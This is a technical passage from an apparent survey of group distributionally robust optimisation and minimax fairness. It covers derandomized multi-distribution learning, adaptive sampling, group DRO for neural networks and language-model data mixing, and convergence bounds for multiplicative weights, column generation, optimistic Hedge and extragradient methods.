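The algorithms of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, of Zhang and colleagues, and of Peng return a mixture of classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who must return a single classifier from the class needs about dg/ε² examples in the worst case, so returning a mixture can save a lot of data. A single classifier drawn from the mixture can do much worse than the mixture on some group. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with g classifiers, each always wrong on a different group and right on all the others. An equal mixture of them has an expected error of only 1/g on every group, but any one of them has an error of 1 on some group.

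A majority vote corrects all the errors in that example, but no efficient method works in general. Suppose we have a collection of overlapping sets of points, and each set defines two groups containing the same points, one with every point labelled "yes" and one with every point labelled "no". A fixed predictor that answers "yes" on a share q of a set has error 1 − q on the "yes" group and q on the "no" group, so it can keep both errors at 1/2 only by splitting the set evenly.

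A fixed predictor that performs well on all the groups must therefore split every set almost evenly. It is NP-hard to tell whether a perfect split exists or whether every labelling leaves some set clearly unbalanced. A random predictor avoids this problem because it can toss a coin at each point, which gives every group an expected error of 1/2. Larsen and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a fast, fixed predictor within ε of the benchmark, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This holds even if the learner knows all the distributions and has a fast training routine.

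The proof requires the same point to have different labels in different groups. Larsen and colleagues show that an efficient conversion exists if the probability of each label, given a person's features, is the same in every group. For each combination of features, the learner draws one classifier from the mixture and always uses its answer for that combination. Two applicants with identical features then get the same answer, which removes one of the main objections to randomised classifiers.

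In a group with many feature combinations, the errors from these draws average out, and the group's error stays close to its expected value. A very common combination could still cause a large error, so the learner first draws about 1/ε² examples from each group to find such combinations and handles them separately. For 50 groups and ε = 0.05, this adds about 20,000 examples. The method assumes a finite number of possible inputs, but its running time grows only with the logarithm of that number.

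The condition holds automatically if the groups are parts of one population and the features show which groups a person belongs to. It can fail if the predictor isn't given group membership, because people with the same recorded features may repay loans at different rates in different groups. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether a fixed predictor could be learned from as little data as the mixture if computing time were unlimited.

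### Drawing more data from the worst-off group in practice

Abernethy and colleagues proposed a simpler sampling rule in 2022. At each step, their learner measures every group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draws one new example from the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model slightly. As in the algorithm for lexicographic fairness, switching straight to the worst-off group is safe because the model changes gradually. The rule is easy to add to existing training code, but it needs both a comparison set and a supply of new examples. Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, sampling error in the comparison set appears twice in the final bound. A small group with few comparison examples therefore limits the accuracy, however many new examples the learner draws.

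They also suggest a remedy for when one group is so hard to predict that the learner would sample only from that group. The learner replaces a share p of each group's data with data from the whole population. A larger p gives more weight to the overall loss and less to any single group.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on neural networks by comparing it with Group DRO, a standard method that draws equally from all groups and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. Their version instead draws from each group in proportion to its weight. The table gives some of the worst-group accuracies on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA, and a set of sentence pairs, MultiNLI.

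| Data set and training setting | Group DRO | Adaptive sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.7% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| CelebA, strong regularisation | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 77.7% | 43.1% |

Adaptive sampling had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by a small margin when the training settings already suited Group DRO. In the eighth, MultiNLI with early stopping, it did worse by more than 34 percentage points, although the paper calls the method's advantage consistent. The experiment simulated adaptive sampling by redrawing from the same fixed data sets that Group DRO used, so it doesn't measure how much data collection adaptive sampling would save.

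## Neural networks and language models, with gradient steps instead of best responses

Training a large neural network to completion can take weeks, so few designers could train one for each of the hundreds of best responses that the repeated game needs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains only one model. In each round the learner changes the model slightly to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary updates the group weights as before. A convergence bound still holds if the losses are convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

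### A bound with two online regrets

Let θ be the list of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(θ, k) be group k's loss. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner computes the gradient of the weighted loss, which is the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves θ a short distance the opposite way. If θ leaves the allowed set, the learner moves it to the nearest allowed point.
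2. The adversary updates the group weights as before, with the factor exp(s · L(θₜ, k)) and a small step size s.

After T rounds, the learner returns the average of θ₁, …, θ_T.

A best-responding designer has no positive online regret. A learner who takes gradient steps does, because the current model is usually not the best one for the current weights. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed settings of θ, S the greatest length of the gradient hₜ, and η the learner's step size. If θ* is the best fixed setting in hindsight, one step gives

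‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η hₜ · (θₜ − θ*) + η²S².

For a convex loss, hₜ · (θₜ − θ*) is at least the amount by which θₜ does worse than θ* in that round. A round with a large excess loss therefore brings θ closer to θ*. This can't happen often, because the squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero. Summing over all rounds shows that the learner's total online regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηS²T/2. With η = D/(S√T), the average regret per round is at most DS/√T.

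If losses lie between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the adversary's average online regret by B√(ln g / (2T)), as before. The two bounds combine in three steps:

1. Because the losses are convex, no group's loss under the averaged model exceeds its average loss over the rounds.
2. The largest of these average losses is at most the average weighted loss plus the adversary's average online regret.
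3. The average weighted loss is at most V plus the learner's average online regret, because the minimax model would have had a weighted loss of at most V in every round.

Together they give

largest group loss of the averaged model ≤ V + DS/√T + B√(ln g / (2T)).

With ten groups, DS = 10, B = 1 and an accepted error of 0.05, this takes 49,045 rounds, compared with 461 for best responses. But each round is only one gradient step. If training a model to completion takes 10,000 steps, 461 best responses take 4.6 million steps.

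### Learning from one example at a time

The bound assumes the learner knows every group's exact loss in each round, which requires a pass through all the data. Stochastic group DRO estimates the losses from a few examples, and T is then the number of examples drawn.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that made group DRO popular. The method samples every group equally often. With one example per round, the learner multiplies the gradient by the group's weight and by the number of groups, g, so that the estimate is correct on average. This makes the estimates very noisy when one group has most of the weight.

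Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce the noise by drawing each group with probability equal to its weight. The learner then uses the gradient without reweighting it. The adversary receives a loss for only one group per round and divides it by that group's probability, which makes its estimates correct on average.

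The table uses the constants in their proofs. The last two columns give the number of examples needed for an expected error of 0.05 when DS and B are both 1.

| Method | Bound on the expected error | 10 groups | 100 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | g(DS + B√(2 ln g))/√T | 396,000 | 65 million |
| Sampling by weight, multiplicative update | (DS + B√(2g ln g))/√T | 24,200 | 393,000 |
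| Sampling by weight, Tsallis update | (DS + 2B√g)/√T | 21,500 | 176,000 |

The Tsallis update replaces the exponential in multiplicative weights with a power function, which removes the logarithm. Soma and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of max(DS, B√g)/√T. The number of examples must therefore grow as (D²S² + B²g)/ε², similar to the (d + g)/ε² needed for classification.

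Their hard case for the g term has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. One group has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.2θ and all the others have 0.5 + 0.2(1 − θ), so θ = 1/2 minimizes the highest group loss. If one of the others instead has a loss 0.2 higher, the best choice is θ = 1. For any θ, the highest group loss is at least 0.05 above optimal in one of these two cases. The learner gets only noisy losses and no indication of which group might differ, so it needs enough examples from nearly every group to detect the difference.

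The lower bound still holds, but in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out a gap in the analysis of the two faster methods. That analysis bounds the adversary's regret against a weighting fixed in advance, but the worst-off group depends on the random examples used to train the model. Their own methods account for this dependence and need on the order of g(ln g)/ε² examples, whether the learner draws one example per round or one from every group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the best possible rate as known up to a logarithmic factor.

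Zhang, Bai and colleagues also consider groups with unequal amounts of data. Suppose the smallest group has 100 examples and another has 10,000. A learner that draws equally from both has to stop after 100 rounds, with an error on the order of 1/√100 = 0.1. Their method also runs for 100 rounds but draws 100 examples per round from the larger group, which lowers that group's error to the order of 1/100 + 1/√10,000 = 0.02. In exchange, the objective multiplies each group's loss by a scale factor, so it is no longer exactly the minimax objective.

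Soma and colleagues tested their methods on census data for 48,842 Americans, using a linear model to predict who earns more than $50,000. They defined six groups by race and sex. Both methods converged faster than uniform sampling. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, this advantage increased with the number of groups, as expected from the bounds.

### Why the bound does not cover neural networks

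The bound on the learner's regret relies on convexity. If the loss isn't convex, a gradient step can move the parameters away from the best setting, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

Without convexity, the best single model may also not be a best response to any group weights. Suppose we add a third option to the original two-option table, with a loss of 0.5 for both groups. It is the best single option, since A leaves one group with a loss of 0.8 and B leaves one with 0.6. But for any weights, at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of at most 0.467, so a best-responding designer never picks the new option.

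Sagawa and colleagues construct a case like this with a non-convex loss. The best model has a worst-group loss of 0.6, but every model that minimises a weighted loss has a worst-group loss of 1. Gradient steps can have an advantage over full training here because, under mild conditions, there are weights for which the weighted loss has zero gradient at the best model. The learner could then stop there, even though another model has a lower weighted loss.

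In practice, learners also keep the final network instead of a mixture or an average, because storing and running thousands of copies of a large network takes a lot of memory and compute. The theorem doesn't cover the final network, and in the hundred-round run on the two-option table, no single play came close to the mixture. A network changes much less from round to round than a designer who switches between A and B, but this alone doesn't guarantee a good final model.

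### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large networks often classify every training example correctly. The adversary then has almost no differences in loss between groups to act on, as with the decision tree in the OxonFair experiment.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the data sets from the adaptive sampling experiment. Each has a misleading pattern that holds for most examples. In Waterbirds, for instance, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on new data for the worst-off group.

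| Data set and training setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong regularisation | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, strong regularisation | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

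Under standard settings, both methods classified at least 99 percent of the worst-off group's training examples correctly. Sagawa and colleagues report a 17-point gain from group DRO on Waterbirds, although they write that it brought no improvement under these settings. Even when many networks fit the training data perfectly, the group weights can influence which one training reaches.

Strong regularisation penalises large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as usual, and early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data. Both prevent the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so some errors remain. Under ordinary training, these errors fall in the smallest groups, where they have little effect on the average. With strong regularisation on Waterbirds, the ordinarily trained network classified only 36 percent of the worst-off group's training pictures correctly,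 compared with 97.5 percent for the network trained with group DRO. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues compensate for this by adding C/√n(k) to group k's loss, where n(k) is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant chosen on held-out data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group with 56 pictures. On Waterbirds with strong regularisation, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

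A simpler method gives every group the same total weight throughout training. After tuning, it reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 percent for group DRO. Much of the gain on these two image datasets therefore comes from giving small groups more weight, which doesn't require an adversary. The adversary mattered more on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7 percent and equal weights reached 64.8 percent.

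Later work suggests there are remedies other than strong regularisation. Under standard settings, the adaptive sampling of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao more than doubled group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. OxonFair avoids the problem by choosing decision thresholds on held-out data.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) have the adversary update the group weights using losses at altered training points. For each training example, their algorithm searches for a nearby point with a high loss, subtracting a penalty for its distance from the original. They designed the method for groups whose data change over time, but a network that fits every original example could still have different losses at the altered points. The search adds several gradient computations per example to every round.

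### Mixing training text for a language model

Language models that predict the next word rarely have this problem, because text is partly unpredictable, so the training loss stays well above zero. But some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so an adversary that uses only the loss would concentrate on the least predictable text, just as it concentrates on groups with noisy labels.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use excess losses to avoid this. Their groups are the sources of the training text, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. The method has three steps:

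1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where a source's loss is the amount by which this model predicts its text worse than the reference model does. Record the average weight of each source over the run.
3. Train a large model in the ordinary way, drawing text from each source in proportion to its average weight.

The method keeps the adversary's average weights and discards the model trained against them. The convergence theorem gives no guarantee for the large model, even with convex losses. In the two-option table, a designer who trained once on the adversary's average weights would get either A or B, not the mixture.

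The weights worked well on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Training two 280-million-parameter models to set the weights for an 8-billion-parameter model took 8 percent of the compute used to train the large model. The large model predicted text from every source better than one trained on the default mixture. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 for the default model.

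The share of Pile-CC, a source of general web pages, rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. With a small model of 1 billion parameters, a different web source received the most weight, so the weights depend on the model used to find them. On a second collection with only eight sources, the first set of weights did about as well as equal shares. Repeating the procedure with those weights as the starting mixture produced weights that did about as well as ones tuned on the test tasks.

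### Reasoning training with classes of problems

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use group weights to train language models on mathematics problems. Their baseline is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes four answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

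The groups are ten classes of problems, sorted by difficulty. A problem's class depends on how often at least one of eight answers was correct in recent attempts. Class 0 contains problems with a success rate below 10 percent, and class 9 those with 90 percent or more. Problems change class as the model improves.

The adversary keeps a score for each class and updates it by the rule

new score = 0.88 × old score + 0.12 × latest average loss,

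and the class's weight is exp(0.65 × score). The learner multiplies each problem's contribution to the gradient by its class's weight, up to a maximum of 15.

Unlike multiplicative weights, this rule limits how far apart the weights can move. If one class's loss always exceeded another's by 1, multiplicative weights with the same step size would nearly double the ratio of their weights each round, without limit. With the moving average, the ratio levels off at 1.9. The rule therefore approximates a smoothed version of the largest loss, which can exceed the true largest loss by up to (ln 10)/0.65, or about 3.5. This guarantee is weak unless the losses are much larger than that.

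The paper's convergence theorem has the same form as the two-regret bound above. It assumes fixed groups, convex and bounded losses, and multiplicative weights, and its guarantee applies to the averaged parameters. Panaganti and colleagues state that neural networks trained with GRPO don't meet the theorem's assumptions and describe it as an idealised way of understanding the method. The experiments also use changing groups and the moving-average rule, which the theorem doesn't cover.

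Another difficulty is that a problem the model never solves doesn't have a high loss under the paper's definition. GRPO rescales the rewards so that they average zero over the four answers to a problem. A problem's loss is minus the average of these rescaled rewards, adjusted for changes in the model since it wrote the answers, plus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Before the model changes, the loss is therefore almost zero for every problem, easy or hard.

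This may help explain how the adversary distributed its weight. Early in training, it favoured classes of easier-than-average problems. Later, it put most of its weight on classes 6 to 8, whose problems had success rates between 60 and 90 percent. Panaganti and colleagues interpret this as training at the edge of the model's abilities. This may be a good way to train, but a minimax adversary would put its weight on the class with the lowest success rate.

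They also tested a method that changes the number of answers instead of the weights. The model writes 2 to 12 answers per problem, averaging 4, and the method is meant to assign more where the gradient is noisier. In their analysis, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance. For two equally common classes with variances of 1 and 9, that means 2 and 6 answers, which makes the variance of the combined estimate 20 percent lower than with 4 answers each.

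Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the share of test problems where at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model | GRPO | Class weights | Varying number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

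Both methods gained between 5 and 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9 to 13 percent. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat too high for all three methods. They are also averages over the test problems, so they don't show performance on the hardest class.

A smaller test on MATH, a set of competition problems, measured accuracy on the worst-off group directly. With one answer per problem, it was 33.9 percent with GRPO, 37.7 percent with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 percent with the moving-average rule.

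### Groups of people with different preferences

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) comes closer to the original fairness problem. Its experiment uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from several countries, and treats each country as a group. The model, Gemma-2B, learns which of two answers a country's respondents prefer.

The baseline, IPO, trains on these pairs without group weights. Adding weights that rise for countries with high losses lowered the largest country loss, on average over five runs. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served countries and raised the lowest country accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the model ranked in the same order as the survey respondents, so it doesn't show whether people in each country would find the model's own replies more useful.

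## How many rounds are needed, and when other dynamics are faster

A designer who best-responds to multiplicative weights needs at most (ln g)/(2ε²) rounds to get within ε of the minimax value V. Two lower bounds have the same general form, but neither proves that no faster method exists. The first is a bound on the adversary's online regret against an arbitrary opponent. The second is a bound on the number of best responses a designer needs, and it is strong only when there are very many groups.

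### The worst case for online regret

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that the upper bound on the online regret of multiplicative weights is exact for long runs. Applied to groups, their worst case splits them into two equal halves. For most of the run, every group in one half has a loss of 1 in odd rounds, and every group in the other half has a loss of 1 in even rounds. In the last T^(3/4) rounds, one group has a loss of 1 in every round and the others have none.

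While the teams alternate, the adversary always has slightly too much weight on the team that just had its losses. This adds about s/4 to the regret every two rounds, where s is the step size, or sT/8 in total. In the final phase, the adversary needs time to move its weight to the single group, which adds another (ln g)/s. The sum matches the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality, so even the best constant step size gives a total online regret of about √(T ln g / 2). Varying the step size from round to round can reduce this by at most a third.

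A best-responding designer would never play this whole sequence. Once the single group holds more than half the weight, any option from the alternating phase that spares that group has a lower weighted loss, so the designer would switch back. The result therefore doesn't show that the repeated game needs (ln g)/ε² rounds. In *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, Klein and Young make the same point about Freund and Schapire's earlier lower bound on regret, which gives the opponent more freedom than an oracle has.

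### How many options a mixture needs

The limit on best responses comes from the size of the mixture. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that an equal mixture of about (ln g)/(2ε²) options can always get within ε of V. They draw that many options at random from an optimal mixture. By Hoeffding's inequality, each group's average loss over the draws exceeds V + ε with probability less than 1/g. The expected number of groups above V + ε is then less than 1, so some set of draws leaves no group above it. Althöfer found the same result independently, and *Small Support Equilibria in Large Games* (2013) describes its extension to games that are not zero-sum.

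This is also the number of rounds in the repeated game, which adds at most one option per round. Klein and Young show that some games need mixtures of this order of size. Their result applies to any method that learns about the options only by choosing weights and receiving a best response. For any fixed δ between 0 and 1/2, there are games in which every such method needs at least on the order of

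min( ρ(ln g)/ε², g^(1/2 − δ), n )

best responses to bring the largest group loss down to (1 + ε)V. Here n is the number of options, ρ is roughly the largest possible loss divided by V and must be at least 2, and ε must be below 0.1. The bound covers randomised methods too, provided they never return a wrong answer.

The proof uses a random table of losses, in which each option gives each group a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. An equal mixture of all n options gives every group an expected loss near p, so V is close to p. Suppose the designer uses only ℓ of the options. If there are many more groups than ℓ, some groups will by chance have a loss of 1 under unusually many of those options. An adversary who spreads its weight evenly over these groups gets at least (1 + 3ε)p, however the designer mixes the ℓ options. When ℓ is a small enough multiple of the bound, each set of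 ℓ options is so unlikely to be an exception that, very probably, no set is good enough. Each best response adds only one option, so the designer needs more than ℓ rounds.

The term g^(1/2 − δ) makes the bound weak when there are few groups. With 100 groups, the term is below 10. No argument based on the size of the mixture could give a much stronger bound, because some optimal mixture always uses at most g options. For ε = 0.05 and ρ = 2, the term with ε² becomes the smallest only above about 240 million groups, even ignoring the constants and δ. There might be that many groups if each data point were its own group, as in boosting, but not if the groups are occupations or regions.

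With two groups, a designer needs far fewer than 1/ε² rounds. The adversary's weights depend on a single number, the weight w on group 1. If the best response at w leaves group 1 with the higher loss, the adversary's best weight is at least w, and if it leaves group 2 with the higher loss, the best weight is at most w. Each call to the oracle therefore halves the range of possible best weights. After T calls, the best mixture of the answers is within 1/2^T of V. An error of 0.05 takes 5 calls and an error of 0.01 takes 7, while the bounds for multiplicative weights are 139 and 3,466 rounds. The ellipsoid method extends this idea to more groups, and its number of calls grows polynomially with g but logarithmically with 1/ε.

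### Linear programming and column generation

A designer with few enough options to list doesn't need a repeated game at all, because a linear program gives the exact solution. Column generation extends the linear program to larger problems. The designer starts with one option on a list and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear program for the options on the list. This gives their best mixture and the adversary's best weights against them.
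2. Ask the oracle for a best response to those weights.
3. Stop if its weighted loss is no lower than the value of the linear program. Otherwise, add it to the list.

On the original two-option table, the oracle returns B at equal weights. With only B on the list, the adversary does best by putting all its weight on group 1, so the oracle returns A. The linear program then gives A a probability of exactly 1/3 and group 1 a weight of 5/9. A third oracle call confirms that no option has a weighted loss below 0.467 at those weights. Multiplicative weights took 14 rounds to pass the stopping test for an error of 0.05, and its mixture was still only approximate.

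The weights in column generation can also change sharply without improving the solution. Suppose we add option C again, with a loss of 0.4 for both groups. A designer using multiplicative weights finds C, the minimax solution, in the first round and can stop there. Column generation also starts with C, but C alone gives the same loss under any weights, so the linear program may put full weight on group 1. The oracle then returns A. With A and C on the list, the program may put full weight on group 2, and the oracle returns B. Column generation needs a fourth call to confirm that C is optimal.

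Such detours can take many more calls in larger problems, and column generation has no guarantee comparable to (ln g)/(2ε²). Klein and Young's lower bound also covers column generation, so with enough groups it can't avoid the 1/ε² growth. Klein and Young trace this family of methods to a 1958 paper by Ford and Fulkerson, which Dantzig and Wolfe generalised. For decades, users had to find good weights largely by trial and error. In 1979, Shapiro wrote that progress with a related method took "the correct combination of artistic expertise and luck".

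### Optimistic Hedge

If both players change their strategies gradually, each can predict the other's next move fairly well. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the latest loss twice, the second time as a prediction of the next one. The adversary's weights become

weight of group k in round t + 1 ∝ exp( s · [L₁(k) + L₂(k) + … + Lₜ(k) + Lₜ(k)] ),

where Lₜ(k) is group k's expected loss in round t. The designer no longer best-responds. Instead, the designer keeps a probability for every option and updates it by the same rule with a minus sign.

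Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, sets out why this is faster. For losses between −1 and 1, the adversary's online regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- (ln g)/s, the cost of starting without knowing which group is worst off;
- s times the sum of the squared changes in the group losses from round to round;
- minus 1/(4s) times the sum of the squared changes in the adversary's own weights.

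The designer has a bound of the same form. The group losses change only when the designer's probabilities change, and by no more than those probabilities do. With s = 1/2, each player's negative term therefore cancels the changes in the other player's losses. Only the starting terms and a small constant remain, so the two players' online regrets add up to at most 2 ln(gn) + 1, however long they play, where n is the number of options. Dividing this bound by T shows that their average strategies approach equilibrium at rate 1/T.

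Rescaling losses from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles every error, so (ln(gn) + 1/2)/ε rounds are enough on the original scale. The table compares the two methods for 10 groups and 1,000 options.

| Accepted error | Multiplicative weights with best responses | Optimistic Hedge for both players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 461 | 195 |
| 0.01 | 11,513 | 972 |
| 0.001 | 1,151,293 | 9,711 |

Tsuchiya also proves that the sum of the two regrets can get arbitrarily close to 2 ln(gn), so the leading constant is exact. In the hard case, each player has one choice that is slightly better than all the others, but both players start from equal weights and take time to find theirs. The lower bound applies only to optimistic Hedge. In this same game, a player who always picked the best choice so far would have regret that doesn't grow with the number of choices, although that rule fails badly in other games.

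The constant improves if each player knows how many choices the other has and sets the step size accordingly. The sum of the regrets is then about 4√(ln g · ln n). The paper's discussion has 2 instead of 4, but 4 follows from its theorems. The improvement is largest when one player has far more choices than the other, as in many fairness problems. For 10 groups and 255 billion menus of portfolios, the full bound falls from about 58 to 33, though updating a probability for every menu would still be impractical.

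### Why a best-responding designer does not get the faster rate

The argument for the 1/T rate fails if only the adversary uses the optimistic rule and the designer keeps the oracle, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the best response to a completely different option. On the two-option table, each switch from B to A cuts group 1's loss from 0.6 to 0.2. The squared changes in the group losses then add up in proportion to T, and the designer's bound no longer has a negative term to cancel them.

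Prediction can even increase regret. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, calculate that small oscillations in a player's losses change the growth of online regret in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω, where ω is the angle the oscillation moves through each round. Oscillations with a period longer than six rounds therefore reduce regret, because the latest loss is a good guide to the next one, while faster oscillations increase it.

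If the adversary switches to the optimistic rule with the same step size, the designer still repeats the sequence A, B, B, but the adversary's online regret, which the guarantee relies on, roughly doubles from about 0.007 to 0.015 per three-round cycle. The designer's mixture is no worse, since A and B still appear in the right proportions.

### Extragradient methods for smooth losses

Methods that compute more than best responses can use fewer rounds than Klein and Young's limit. Some solve a harder, nonlinear problem in each round and need only on the order of 1/ε rounds, but the extra work can cancel the gain. For routing several commodities through one network, Klein and Young note that such methods have a total running time that is longer by a factor of at least the number of commodities, apart from the dependence on ε.

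If the losses are smooth and convex in a model's parameters, the learner can use the extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976. In each round, both players take a trial gradient step and compute the gradients at the point they reach. They then return to where they started and use those gradients to take the real step, which lets each player account for how the other is about to respond. Over T rounds, the average of the points approaches the solution at rate 1/T, compared with a bound of 1/√T for ordinary gradient steps. Each round takes two gradient computations instead of one.

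The usual extragradient method requires a bound on how quickly the gradients can change, which is hard to estimate. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* presents a version that adjusts the step size during the run instead. The paper tests it on a linear classifier for synthetic groups that differ in their share of positive labels and amount of label noise. The loss is exponential, so there is no global bound on how quickly the gradients change.

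| Groups | People per group | Features | Time for the two faster versions | Time for the third version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 50 | 4.9 to 5.0 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 3.6 to 3.7 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

All three versions took roughly 10,000 rounds to reach a residual of 10⁻⁶, where the residual measures how far a small gradient step would still move the solution. Only one of the earlier methods in the comparison avoided numerical overflow, and it was too slow to reach that target. These results show that the new step sizes are robust, but they don't establish that extragradient steps are faster than the repeated game with best responses, which the experiment did not include. The paper doesn't report the worst-off group's loss. It also gives the labels as 0 and 1, but the printed formula would then assign everyone labelled 0 a fixed loss of 1, so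 the code presumably uses −1 and 1.

### Choosing between the methods

| Problem | Suitable method | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few enough options to list | Linear program | Becomes impossible when options are combinations of many smaller choices |
| Few groups and an exact oracle | Column generation | Weights can jump, with no useful limit on the number of calls |
| Very many options, and the designer wants a guarantee | Multiplicative weights with best responses | Halving the error takes four times as many rounds |
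| Options and groups both short enough to store, but too many for a linear program | Optimistic Hedge for both players | Every round updates every option |
| Smooth convex losses | Extragradient | Needs full gradients, and a single model instead of a list of options |

### What happens in the last round

All the guarantees for multiplicative weights concern averages. If both players use the plain rule, their strategies in individual rounds need not converge. In a 2018 paper that Dagan and colleagues cite, Bailey and Piliouras showed that the strategies drift away from an equilibrium in which both players mix. Nearby, the strategies circle the equilibrium, but each step follows the tangent and so ends slightly further out. If a step is a tenth as long as the distance to the equilibrium, that distance grows by about 0.5 percent per round. The averages still converge because the points lie on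 all sides of the equilibrium.

Optimistic Hedge corrects the drift. Dagan and colleagues report that optimistic methods converge in the last round if the equilibrium is unique, though not always quickly. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves the same kind of convergence, also assuming a unique equilibrium, for a rule in which each player updates against the opponent's likely best response. This rule approaches the equilibrium faster at first. Almost all games with randomly chosen losses have a unique equilibrium, but a designer's problem may have several optimal mixtures if, for example, two options have identical group losses.

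Tsuchiya describes a simpler method, due to Cai and colleagues, that doesn't need this assumption. Each player runs optimistic Hedge in the background but plays the average of the strategies it has produced so far. Each player can recover the losses under the latest unaveraged strategy by subtraction from the losses under the averages, so optimistic Hedge runs just as it would without averaging. For losses between −1 and 1, the strategies played in round t are within about 2 ln(gn)/t of equilibrium.

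For smooth convex losses, the last point of an extragradient run is a single model the learner can use directly. The proven rate for the last point is only slightly better than 1/√T, but it often does better in practice. In the extragradient paper's test on a random game with 1,000 choices per player, the last point of the standard method reached the target accuracy in 0.63 seconds, while the average took 5.03 seconds. Averaging can also spoil useful features of a solution, such as having many parameters equal to zero.

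When the options are discrete, convergence applies to the designer's probability distribution, and the designer still has to draw a single option from it. On the two-option table, a convergent method ends with probability 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B, the same mixture that averaging gives. The last distribution may be harder to use than an average of T best responses. Multiplicative updates never reduce a probability to exactly zero, so the last distribution includes every option, while the average includes at most T.
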